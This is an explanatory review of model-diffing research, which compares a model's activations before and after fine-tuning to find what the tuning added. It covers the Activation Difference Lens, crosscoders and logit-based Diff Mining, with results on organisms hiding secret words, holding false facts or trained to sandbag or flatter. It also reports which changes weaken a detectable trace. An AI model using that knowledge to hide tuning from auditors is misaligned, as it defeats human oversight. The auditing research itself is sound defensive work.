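# Does fine-tuning on web text leave a detectable signal inside a language model?

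## What is being compared and what counts as a signal

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, usually in two phases. Pre-training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it predicts each next word or word fragment in a very large corpus, mostly from the web. The result is called a pre-trained model, or base model. Any further training of that model is fine-tuning, whatever the data. Someone with copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning can run the same text through both and compare what happens inside them. Researchers call this model diffing. The question here is how much it reveals about the fine-tuning data, especially when that data was ordinary web text.

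The question matters most to an auditor who has both models and wants to know what fine-tuning added. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) points out that fine-tuning takes far less computation than pre-training and makes more targeted changes, so the changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. Many worrying behaviours also emerge at this stage, including sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this approach to software review, where a programmer reads the 50 lines that changed and not the million that didn't. Its example is the sycophancy that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, which a comparison with the previous version might have flagged before release.

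Searching without such a guide is slow. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing contest with 52 hidden biases, in which some teams failed after tens of researcher-hours. In another, auditors had to identify models that underperformed on purpose, and they classified one of five correctly. Developers have begun to compare the internals of models too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has a section on "internals based diffing".

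### Kinds of fine-tuning

A base model continues text. Given a quiz question, it may well produce another one, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions tend to come in lists in its training data, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. Chat fine-tuning turns this predictor into an assistant through supervised training on broad sets of instructions and conversations. One sample might be the request "Explain in two sentences why the sky is blue", followed by a good two-sentence explanation. The objective is still next-token prediction, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes, now applied to pairs of prompt and response. *Instella* (2025) describes a small open model fine-tuned on 2.3 million such pairs.

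Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements of which response is better. Each sample, as *WildTrace* (2026) describes it, contains a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. For the question about the sky, the preferred answer might be a clear explanation and the rejected answer a rambling one. Developers can use these comparisons to train a separate reward model, which scores answers, and then improve the language model against those scores by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model's weights directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. Instella's developers applied DPO after the supervised stage, on 0.76 billion tokens. Many recipes add a round of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the result, for instance whether a mathematical answer is right.

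In narrow fine-tuning, all the samples share one topic or behaviour. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, trained models on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. The documents all promote the same false tips for baking cakes, typically claiming that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F and use butter straight from the freezer. Researchers call a model like this a model organism, because they deliberately train it to have a known behaviour so that they can test detection methods on it. Other model organisms hide a secret word in a guessing game or give risky financial advice.

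Continued training on web text has no target topic or format. One sample might be a forum thread about a leaking tap, the next a football report, and the next a page of shipping terms. The training objective is the same as for the cake documents, which Minder and colleagues trained their models on as if they were extra pre-training data. The two cases differ only in what the documents have in common.

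Some models have had more than one kind of training, and the amount of training also varies widely. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied two relatives of the same Qwen model. One was trained with a single pass of DPO on a small dataset meant to make its tone more human. The other was further pre-trained on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, heavy in code, and then instruction-tuned again. If the first showed a weak signal and the second a strong one, that would be weak evidence about DPO itself, because the models also differ in how much training they received.

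### From a sentence to an activation difference

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

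The activation difference is a subtraction:

δ = h′ − h

Here h is the original model's activation for a given token at a given layer, and h′ is the fine-tuned model's activation for the same token at the same layer. Because these models process text from left to right, an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. Both models are given the same text, so any difference between h and h′ comes from the change in weights.

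A single δ still depends on the text, since the same change in weights affects different sentences differently. Averaging over many texts cancels much of that variation and keeps whatever is constant. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) averages over the first few tokens of random text and then interprets the result. Kocher and colleagues apply the same subtraction to logits, which requires no access to the model's internals, though both models must split text into the same tokens.

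The result also depends on which model counts as the original. If a developer trains a chat model on cake documents, subtracting the original chat model's activations isolates the effect of the cake training, while subtracting the base model's activations leaves the effect of chat fine-tuning mixed in. Minder and colleagues ran both comparisons because they considered the mixed one closer to what an auditor would face.

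Comparing two models' internals is not always better than comparing their behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested a method based on internal features against one in which a language model describes how the two models' behaviour differs. The methods performed about equally well, and the language model's descriptions were usually more abstract.

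### Web text as tuning data and as probe text

Web text has two roles in these experiments. It is tuning data when a model trains on it, and probe text when researchers run it through both finished models to compare them, without changing any weights. Minder and colleagues use it in both roles and give both the same symbol. They measured activation differences on 10,000 samples from a pre-training corpus, which served as probe text. In a separate experiment, they added up to 80,000 web documents to the 40,000 cake documents before training, which made the web text tuning data. Detecting cake training with web text as the probe does not show whether training on web text would itself be detectable.

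Auditors probe with general text because they do not know the topic in advance. They pay for this in signal strength. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured the cost with a quantity they call activation shift, which is the mean squared distance between h′ and h, after rescaling both to a standard length, divided by the typical spread of the original model's activations across neutral prompts. Zero means that fine-tuning left the activation where it was, and one means that it moved the activation about as far as neutral prompts differ from one another. Their test models were organisms that conceal a secret word:

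| Original model | Median shift, neutral prompts | Median shift, prompts from the guessing game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 |

Text from the tuning domain moved activations roughly three to five times as far as neutral text. A probe can also miss a behaviour that depends on context. Kocher and colleagues found that an ordinary web corpus was enough for most of the models they examined, but a multilingual corpus revealed more in models whose behaviour depended on the language of the query.

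### Four senses of "detectable"

Researchers who call fine-tuning detectable may mean any of four things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the two models have a *bare difference*, meaning that they produce different activations for the same text. Almost any fine-tuning produces one, because it changes the weights, which determine the activations. The 0.088 in the table is a bare difference. An auditor can infer from it that someone trained the model further, but can't infer anything about the data.

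A *difference above baseline* is larger or more informative than what the same measurement yields when there is nothing to find. Much depends on the choice of baseline. Minder and colleagues translate the average activation difference into tokens, count how many concern the tuning topic, and then do the same with each model's average activation on its own. This comparison revealed a false positive for one organism, which had learned false claims about comments in computer code. For Gemma3 1B, the measurement produced many coding tokens even from the model before that training. In a similar control, Blasi Núñez and colleagues used a trained network that describes an activation in words, and checked how often its descriptions of one organism mentioned the secret words of the others. The descriptions mentioned "book" for every organism, so the network's high success rate on the one that was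 hiding "book" means little.

A *readable trace* is a difference from which someone can infer the content of the fine-tuning data. Readability is a matter of degree. On the five-point scale that Minder and colleagues use for false-fact organisms, identifying the rough topic scores 2, while a 5 requires giving more than three quarters of the key facts in general terms and at least a quarter of them exactly. Readability also depends on the method. Blasi Núñez and colleagues graded several methods on the same three organisms, trained respectively on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and talk of extreme sports. ADL averaged 3.55, their own verbal descriptions 2.67, and an agent that could only question the models 1.80. A report of "no readable trace" therefore means only that the methods tried did not find one.

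An invented example shows how a model can have a bare difference but no readable trace. Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, and an auditor recorded them at the fifth token of three unrelated sentences, before and after continued training on assorted web pages. The differences are (0.2, −0.1), (−0.1, 0.2) and (−0.1, −0.1). None is zero, so the models differ. But their average is (0, 0), which doesn't indicate a topic, and suppose too that each difference on its own reflects its sentence and nothing recognisable from the training pages. If the developer had used the cake documents instead, the differences might have been (0.5, 0.1), (0.4, 0) and (0.6, −0.1). These average to (0.5, 0), which is a clue if the first number tracks food. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and experiments are needed to show whether the effects of web text cancel in this way.

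The remaining claim is that a particular response is *attributable to fine-tuning*. A readable trace is not enough to establish this. An auditor may be sure that a model was trained on cake documents and still not know whether its advice about vanilla comes from them or from the thousands of recipes in the pre-training corpus. Dumas and colleagues observe that base models can probably be sycophantic too, and that fine-tuning likely changes how often they are and in response to what. Methods that work on internal concepts face the same difficulty. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists attributing a tuned model's features to the tuning itself as an open challenge. One remedy it describes starts from a dictionary of concepts learned from the base model and introduces the new data and the new model in separate steps, so that researchers can distinguish their effects. Another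 approach, Tuning Contribution (TuCo), assigns a share of the computation on a given prompt to fine-tuning. Even a successful attribution does not show what the developer intended. Anthropic cautions that its tool finds features exclusive to one model but does not show whether someone trained them in deliberately or they arose by accident from the data.

The four claims do not all require the original model. Showing a bare difference or a difference above baseline does, since there must be something to subtract. Attribution also requires the original, or a good stand-in for it, because the claim concerns what the model would have done without the tuning. But the content of the training data can sometimes be detected from the tuned model alone. Minder and colleagues retrained all the weights of Gemma3 1B on false facts and could then decode relevant tokens from the tuned model's activations.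 Most of their other organisms had only a small set of added weights. Their word-guessing organisms revealed what they had been trained on in conversation. These are extreme cases, and with weaker tuning, detecting the content depends mostly on subtracting the original model.

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that developers who publish a model's weights often release the base model too. This is one reason nearly all published comparisons are of open models. An outside auditor of a closed model usually has neither the base model nor the activations, and must rely on the developer to make the comparison.

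## Narrow fine-tuning read from activations on random web text

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning can leave a readable trace comes from models tuned on a single topic. Minder and colleagues examined 33 such models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025, later at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026). They ran the opening words of unrelated web pages through each model and its original version. For most of the models, the differences in activations were enough to work out roughly what the tuning data was about.

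### How the Activation Difference Lens works

ADL begins with 10,000 samples of general web text. Both models process the first five tokens of each sample, and the researcher records their activations at the middle layer. The researcher then averages the activation differences separately for each position j:

δ̄ⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ) over the 10,000 samples, for j = 1 to 5

This gives five vectors, each a list of a thousand or more numbers with no obvious meaning. The rest of the method turns them into something a person can interpret.

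The simplest way to read δ̄ⱼ is the Logit Lens. It applies the model's last step, which converts an activation into logits, directly to δ̄ⱼ, as if the vector had already passed through all the layers, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This takes little compute, but it assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of how to detect hidden triggers in models, relaxes this assumption. It first multiplies the difference by a matrix J, which estimates how a small shift at that layer would change the original model's final activation, and then applies the Logit Lens to Jδ̄ⱼ, so the tokens reflect the effect the difference would have later in the model.

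Patchscope uses the fine-tuned model itself to translate δ̄ⱼ into tokens. The researcher gives the model a short prompt that repeats items in pairs, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. This pattern encourages the model to repeat whatever comes next. At the middle layer, the researcher replaces the question mark's activation with a scaled copy of δ̄ⱼ and looks at which tokens the model predicts. If the vector represents baking, the model should predict words about baking.

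The choice of example words affects the output, so Minder and colleagues used three different sets and kept only tokens that ranked among the top 16,384 with all of them. They also tried 30 scaling factors and had a language model without access to the tuning topic choose the one whose tokens formed the most coherent group. Choosing the most coherent of 30 lists could still make a meaningless vector look meaningful, which is one reason the comparison with each model's ordinary average activation matters.

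The third readout, steering, produces whole texts. While the fine-tuned model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of δ̄ⱼ to the activation of every token, which exaggerates whatever the tuning added. Too large a multiple makes the output incoherent, so Minder and colleagues searched for the largest one at which a language model still rated at least eight of ten outputs coherent. They then gave the steered model 20 everyday requests, including one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

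When a model trained on the cake documents read web text unrelated to baking, the Patchscope tokens at the first position included "Cake", "Culinary" and "masterful". "Masterful" suits the tone of the documents, which present their tips as the secrets of professionals. Steering likewise moved the model's answers towards both the subject and the style of the documents. An auditor who saw these tokens would know to ask about cakes, but would not yet know that the model recommends a 450°F oven.

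### Results across 33 model organisms

The organisms belong to four families and use seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen series, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Models in the largest family learned false facts from synthetic documents. Besides the cake tips, these included claims that Kansas voted to remove abortion protections, when the measure actually failed, and that Roman concrete absorbs methane. The second family shows emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful advice in one area starts to behave badly in others. Models in the third play a guessing game in which they keep a word secret. The last organism acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, an example of subliminal learning.

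Minder and colleagues wrote a separate five-point grading scale for each family, on which a 1 means that a description of the tuning contains no valid information. Their main results use two thresholds, grades 2 and 4:

| Family | Organisms | Enough for a 2 | Enough for a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | The rough topic | About a quarter of the key facts in general terms, or a tenth exactly |
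| Emergent misalignment | 6 | The rough topic, or a peculiar way of giving advice | The topic, and that something about the training is unsafe |
| Word guessing | 6 | A guess in the area of the hidden word | The word and its importance, or the guessing game |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | Animals | A preference for a similar animal, such as a dog |

Before testing whether anyone could identify the tuning, they measured how much information about it the vectors contained. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, received a description of the tuning data and the top 20 Patchscope tokens for each position. It reviewed the tokens three times in different orders, and a token counted as relevant only if the judge marked it relevant every time. At the best position, between 20% and 80% of the tokens were relevant, depending on the organism and model. The average activations of either model alone scored much lower,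 apart from the false positive with code comments in Gemma3 1B. The Logit Lens gave a similar but weaker pattern. Steered texts were also much closer in meaning to the tuning data than unsteered ones.

Picking out four relevant tokens among 20 is harder for an auditor who doesn't know the answer than for a judge that already does.

### What an automated auditor could work out

To test this, Minder and colleagues built an agent from GPT-5 and asked it to infer what each model had learned. The agent saw the Logit Lens and Patchscope tokens for all five positions, plus a steered and an unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests. It could also ask the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions. A second agent saw only the unsteered answers but could ask up to 50 questions. The researchers told neither agent what kinds of fine-tuning to expect. They ran each version five times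 per organism and averaged the grades.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With ADL and five questions, the agent found the broad objective of all but three organisms (91%). That level, a score of 2, often requires only the rough topic, and the agent reached a detailed understanding in under a third of cases. It did worse without ADL, even with fifty questions, except on the word-guessing family, where it did very well because those models readily mention the game in their answers.

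ADL also helped when the agent ran on GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model that does not reason before it answers. The agent with ADL scored at least 2 for 97% of organisms and at least 4 for 60%, compared with 12% and 6% for the agent without it. These figures come from a single run, so they do not show that the weaker agent was better than GPT-5 at using the vectors. In a statistical analysis of the individual grades, access to ADL had the largest positive effect. Extra questions also helped, while replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro made no clear difference.

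*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) questions how much of this success comes from the activation differences. Its crosscoder, a dictionary of concepts learned jointly from two models' activations, scores about as well as ADL on four evaluation tasks without an agent that asks questions. The paper attributes ADL's lead in some settings to its agent, which can guess a topic such as risky financial advice and then ask about it. But taking away all five questions lowered the share of organisms graded 2 or higher only from 91% to 82%, which suggests that such guessing explains only a small part of ADL's lead over ordinary questioning. The agent still had to interpret the tokens and sample texts, so the result depends on its skill as well as on the activation differences.

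Another research group, Blasi Núñez and colleagues, later compared methods and also found that ADL scored well above an agent that had no activation data and could ask up to five questions.

### How far the graders agreed

Language models did nearly all the judging in these experiments, so Minder and colleagues repeated several steps with other graders. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and about 0 when their agreement is no better than chance.

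Ratings from GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed well on the agents' final descriptions (alpha of 0.81) and less well on whether individual tokens were relevant (0.65). GPT-5 mini gave the highest ratings and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest. The range of 20% to 80% comes from GPT-5 mini, so a stricter judge would have given lower figures. With every judge, however, the activation difference yielded many more relevant tokens than either model's average activation.

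Agreement was weakest (0.55) on which of the 30 Patchscope scaling factors gave the most coherent tokens. Minder and colleagues suspect that their instruction was too loose, but they accept the noise because the agent performed well anyway. That is reasonable for a claim about broad topics, but small differences between organisms deserve less trust. Agreement among language models also cannot rule out errors they all share.

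### Where the trace appears

The method doesn't require the first five tokens. Minder and colleagues looked as far as position 128 and found that the most informative position varied between models and organisms, though later positions generally carried less information. An agent given data from only one position did about equally well with any of the first few. Its results were more erratic at later positions, but even late ones contained some information about the tuning.

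In Gemma3 1B, the first position always holds the same start-of-text marker, so the difference there is identical for all 10,000 samples. It shows how fine-tuning changed the state the model is in before it reads any words.

In tests at a quarter, half, three quarters and the full depth of Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, the share of relevant tokens rose towards the end and was highest at the last layer, but steering worked best in the middle. ADL uses both tokens and steering, so the middle layer is a sensible compromise, though Minder and colleagues think a slightly later one might do better.

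The strong result at the last layer suggests that logits alone may be enough. Kocher and colleagues, who include three of the ADL researchers, tested this with their logit-based method, Diff Mining. At each position of each web sample, Diff Mining lists the tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning, typically the top 100, and then finds the tokens that appear most often in these lists. Even when the tuning data contained only false-fact documents, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL and led to better grades for the agent. Kocher and colleagues say that ADL needs a very prominent signal, whereas counting can also pick up tokens that are still unlikely but have become slightly more likely in many contexts.

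They also examined a model trained on both the cake tips and the false claims about code comments. Grouping tokens that tend to rise together produced one cluster about baking, another about code, and a third made up almost entirely of word fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings of the synthetic documents. The trace therefore reflected the documents' formatting as well as their subject matter.

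Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the training method used for most of the organisms, is not the cause of the trace. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When Minder and colleagues retrained three models on three false facts each, this time adjusting all the weights, the trace became slightly stronger.

The trace was still detectable when the researchers subtracted the base model's activations instead of the chat model's, which they did for five false-fact organisms on each of two small models. The tuning topic was less prominent in the vectors, but the agent's grades were not significantly different. Training on 40,000 documents about one subject was still visible even though the difference now included the effects of much broader chat training. Minder and colleagues relate this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites what a network learned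 before.

### Why a model would carry its topic everywhere

Minder and colleagues explain the model's bias towards cakes on unrelated text, such as a football report, as a form of overfitting. Every document in the fine-tuning set is about cakes, so a constant bias towards baking makes each one a little easier to predict, and training reinforces it. The bias doesn't help with unrelated text, but the set contains no such text to train the model to suppress it.

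They tested this account by removing the push and measuring how well the model then predicted text. They ran both models on the same text and, at the middle layer, replaced part of the fine-tuned model's activation with the original model's:

h̃ = P h + (I − P) h′, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P keeps the part of an activation that lies along the average difference δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. The new activation h̃ matches the original model along δ̄ and the fine-tuned model in all perpendicular directions. For example, suppose each activation has two numbers and δ̄ is (0.5, 0), so P keeps only the first number. If the original activation is (1.0, 2.0) and the fine-tuned one is (1.6, 2.3), the new activation is (1.0, 2.3).

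The outcome is the change in loss, a measure of prediction error:

effect = loss with h̃ − loss with h′

A positive effect means that the model predicts worse without the push. If the overfitting account is right, the effect should be positive on the tuning documents and negative on web text.

On the tuning documents, the average effect over three false facts was clearly positive for all three models. On web text it was negative for Qwen3 1.7B and the Llama 3.2 model, meaning that they predicted ordinary text better after the replacement. To check that these results were specific to δ̄, the researchers repeated the replacement along 64 other directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random points in chat data. These replacements had effects close to zero in Qwen and Llama.

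Gemma3 1B did not fit the second prediction. Its loss on web text rose slightly after the replacement, by about as much as with the random directions. Minder and colleagues attribute this to how far the fine-tuned Gemma had moved from its original, since putting part of one model into a very different one does damage whichever direction is used. The effect on Gemma's tuning documents was still much larger than with the random directions, so the push clearly helped there, but it is unknown whether it hurt on web text.

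The test gives good evidence that the direction is useful for the tuning data. It gives weaker evidence of overfitting in the usual sense, doing well on the training examples and worse on new ones of the same kind, because it compared tuning documents with general web text. A model that had simply specialised in cakes would show the same pattern. Minder and colleagues say the underlying mechanism remains unclear.

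The researchers' attempts to weaken the trace also fit the account. Training on fewer documents reduced it, although this also instilled the false facts less firmly. Mixing unrelated web text into the tuning data reduced it as well. They also trained new models while continually removing the five difference directions from the middle layer, so that the models could not use them. This shrank the trace only modestly, less than the other changes did, and by the agent's grades it helped in only one of three models. Apparently a model can represent its topic in other directions when the most convenient ones are unavailable.

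### Narrow tuning without a readable trace

Minder and colleagues warn that if a model organism's topic is visible on any text, an auditing method that finds it may still fail on a model with ordinary training. Their method, ADL, found little or nothing in models with broad chat tuning and only a weak signal in models adapted to a wider domain.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) took up this concern and turned ADL into a quality check. Its "activation naturalness" score falls as more of the tokens decoded from the activation difference relate to the tuning objective, and a score of 1 means none do. Organisms trained on synthetic cake documents scored about 0.75 to 0.78. A different research group thus confirmed the original finding on OLMo-2-1B, a model that Minder and colleagues had not used.

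Wang and colleagues got a very different result with their own model organisms. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. This is narrow fine-tuning, since every sample has the same format and trains the same behaviour. Yet every training recipe that used only this data scored at least 0.989, and ADL found almost nothing.

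The overfitting account suggests that this is because the cake models had to predict every word of each document, so a constant push towards baking vocabulary helped throughout. The medical models learned only from the answer choice, where a push towards medical words would hardly help. A quarter of the medical samples also left out the patient characteristic and kept the normal answer, which penalised a model for applying the bias everywhere. The medical sets were also much smaller, with 2,000 samples each against 40,000 documents. Wang and colleagues compared training recipes but did not test these explanations separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

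If the first explanation is right, a shared topic leaves a readable trace only if it usually helps the model predict its training text. The medical models had learned something, since Wang and colleagues kept only those that reliably showed the intended bias. When an auditing agent questioned these models, it could identify some of the biases, most often the racial bias and least often the age bias. Without access to the models' internals, the agent's success depended largely on how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

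## Chat fine-tuning under a simple test and a finer one

Chat fine-tuning gives an auditor far fewer clues than training on 40,000 documents about cakes, because the data includes coding questions, poems, travel plans and refusals. No constant push towards one subject would make all of it easier to predict. If overfitting to a shared topic explains the traces in narrow models, ADL should find little in an ordinary chat model.

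### ADL on three pairs of base and chat models

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* applies this test to the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The decoded tokens were mostly no more relevant to chat training than tokens from the models' ordinary activations, and steering did not bring the answers clearly closer to chat data.

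The exception was Qwen3 1.7B, where the grading model marked seven tokens as relevant at the second position and none at any other. All seven are Chinese connecting phrases, such as "on this basis", "under the condition" and "in the environment". They may reflect the style of the chat data, but the researchers couldn't check whether such phrases were common in it. The grading model also marked some tokens from the ordinary activations of the Llama 3.2 1B chat model as relevant, including "import", "def" and the hash signs that open headings, but the researchers classed these as false positives.

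Those doubtful cases point to a weakness in the test. The researchers did not have the three chat models' training data, so they substituted the Tulu 3 mixture, a public collection of instructions and answers. They also didn't know the exact training recipes, and gave the grader only a generic description of chat tuning. A grader told about the cake documents can check "vanilla" against a list of false tips, but it has no such list for chat tuning, where almost any word might turn up.

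The steering measure probably could not have changed much either, because the test prompts are everyday requests and a chat model's normal answers to them already look like chat data. The researchers cautiously conclude that this type of trace either does not exist in chat models or is harder to detect. For these pairs, they report results for tokens and steering, but not for the agent that did so well on narrow models.

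### Models tuned to a domain

The same researchers also tried ADL on a case broader than the cake documents but narrower than general chat. Another group had adapted Qwen2.5 VL 3B, a model that accepts images as well as text, to the domains of biomedical images, food, and remote sensing (satellite and aerial pictures), using instructions and answers about such images. Each training set covers a single domain, but its samples vary more than those in the narrow sets. For example, an instruction about a plate of food might be a request for a recipe, a description or general help.

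The trace almost disappeared in these models, though steering still had a small effect. Even so, an agent that saw the ADL results and asked no questions clearly outscored one that had no ADL results and could ask 50 questions. An agent could earn one of the lower grades without identifying the domain, such as a 2 for working out that the model had learned to describe images.

The ADL agent did worse when it could also ask five questions. It scored about the same as the agents without ADL, and mostly reported only that the tuning involved visual instructions. The agent could send text but no images, and its transcripts show that it often had the right information at first and then got sidetracked. It would describe an imaginary picture, ask both models to describe it back, and receive similar replies. The researchers found a better question by hand. When they wrote "Tell me about this image"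 and attached nothing, the original model typically refused, while the tuned model often described something close to its training data. The evidence is limited to three models from one family, but the weak trace was still useful in these tests.

### Chat tuning and a narrow topic together

An auditor may have only the base model and a final model that has been through both chat tuning and something narrower. In that case the two effects add up exactly:

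h(narrow) − h(base) = [h(chat) − h(base)] + [h(narrow) − h(chat)]

The same is true of the averages, so when the researchers subtracted the base model from the false-fact models, ADL decoded a vector that was the chat shift plus the narrow shift.

The Logit Lens and Patchscope both still picked out a false-fact topic from a sum that contained the change from base to chat model. This makes the null result for chat tuning more informative, because it shows that the size of that change does not stop the methods from working altogether. The researchers conclude that the narrow signal overpowers any trace of ordinary chat tuning, and that it is artificially strong compared with what a realistic, varied training set would leave.

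### How a crosscoder compares two models

ADL reduces all the changes in a model to one vector per position. Chat tuning could have changed the model in hundreds of ways that each appear only in particular contexts, such as after a request for a summary. Few web pages open with such a request, and averaging over 10,000 pages would dilute any changes that did appear. A method has to keep different contexts separate to find such changes.

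A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation of a single model as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept a person could name. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues used it to compare base and chat models in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), and several of them later developed ADL.

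A crosscoder takes in both models' activations for the same token and computes a strength fⱼ for each entry j, which is zero for most entries. It then rebuilds the two activations separately:

base model: h ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ + b

chat model: h′ ≈ Σ fⱼ d′ⱼ + b′

The strengths are the same in both lines, but each entry has two directions, dⱼ for the base model and d′ⱼ for the chat model. The constants b and b′ are the parts of the activations that don't depend on the text. Suppose an entry has strength 3 on requests for a summary, and its directions are (0, 0) for the base model and (0.2, 0.1) for the chat model. It then adds nothing to the base model's activation and (0.6, 0.3) to the chat model's.

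A zero-length direction for the base model therefore looks like a sign that chat tuning introduced the concept. To measure this, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d′‖ − ‖d‖) / max(‖d′‖, ‖d‖)]

This measure is 0.5 when the two directions are equally long and 1 when the base model's direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues label an entry "chat-only" when the measure is at least 0.9, so the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction.

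### Why many "chat-only" concepts are false

They first trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million tokens each of web text and chat logs. Of its 73,728 entries, 3,176 came out as chat-only. Dumas and colleagues recall in their account of the same work that most of these entries looked like noise.

The fault lay in how the standard crosscoder keeps its dictionary sparse. Besides the reconstruction error, training minimises an L1 penalty:

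penalty = μ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖)

The constant μ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Because the penalty grows with the length of a direction, it can produce false chat-only entries in two ways. Minder and colleagues call the first Complete Shrinkage. If a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, representing it in the base model may improve accuracy too little to offset the added penalty. Training then shrinks the base direction to zero even though the base model contains the concept.

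They call the other problem Latent Decoupling. If a concept is equally present in both models, with a strength of 2 and two directions of length 3, a single shared entry has a penalty of 2 × (3 + 3) = 12, leaving out μ. The crosscoder could instead use one entry for the base model, with a chat direction of zero, and another for the chat model, with a base direction of zero. Their combined penalty is also 12 (2 × 3 + 2 × 3), and they rebuild the activations equally well. The training objective therefore doesn't favour the shared entry, so one ordinary concept may appear as a base-only entry and a chat-only entry.

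To catch false entries, the researchers developed a check called Latent Scaling. It asks how well the supposedly chat-only direction would explain the base model's activations if it were allowed to. For each entry, they find the multiplier β that gives the best fit:

β(base) = the β that minimises Σ ‖β fⱼ(x) d′ⱼ − h(x)‖² over all texts x

They find β(chat) in the same way, with h′ in place of h, and take the ratio ν = β(base) / β(chat). A value near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

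In a simplified case, β is the concept's strength multiplied by the fraction of the entry's active texts in which the concept is present. Suppose an entry is active on 100 texts. The chat model's activations contain the concept with strength 2 on all of them, so β(chat) is 2. If the base model's activations contain it with the same strength on 90 of the texts, β(base) is 1.8 and ν is 0.9, so the entry is not chat-specific, whatever the length of its base direction. If the base model's activations contain it on only five of the texts, β(base) is 0.1 and ν is 0.05.

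The same calculation can identify the cause of a false entry. The researchers apply it separately to the part of the base activation that the crosscoder rebuilds and to the part it misses. If a concept appears in the missed part, the cause is Complete Shrinkage. If it appears in the rebuilt part, the concept has been decoupled, because other entries already represent it. The researchers count an entry as truly chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the missed part and below 0.5 for the rebuilt part. Most of the 3,176 entries did not meet this standard. The researchers also found 109 decoupled pairs directly, each made up of a chat-only entry and a base-only entry that pointed in almost the same direction.

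### A crosscoder without the length penalty

The remedy was the BatchTopK crosscoder, which enforces sparsity without penalising length. For each batch of texts, it keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations, an average of 100 entries per token in the Gemma experiment, and sets the rest to zero. Without the length penalty, there is no pressure to shrink a weak base direction. The limit also favours representing a shared concept with a single entry, because a decoupled pair would use two of the kept activations instead of one.

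Minder and colleagues compared the two versions on five pairs of models. The table counts the entries that each crosscoder assigned to the tuned model alone, and the share of those that Latent Scaling exposed as false, with a ratio above 0.6:

| Original model and further training | L1 crosscoder | False | BatchTopK crosscoder | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base to chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
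| Llama 3.1 8B, base to chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base to chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, to medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, to longer reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma had 301 entries with Latent Scaling ratios below 0.2, regardless of length, while the L1 version had 13. BatchTopK's smaller counts when length is considered therefore do not mean that it finds fewer real differences.

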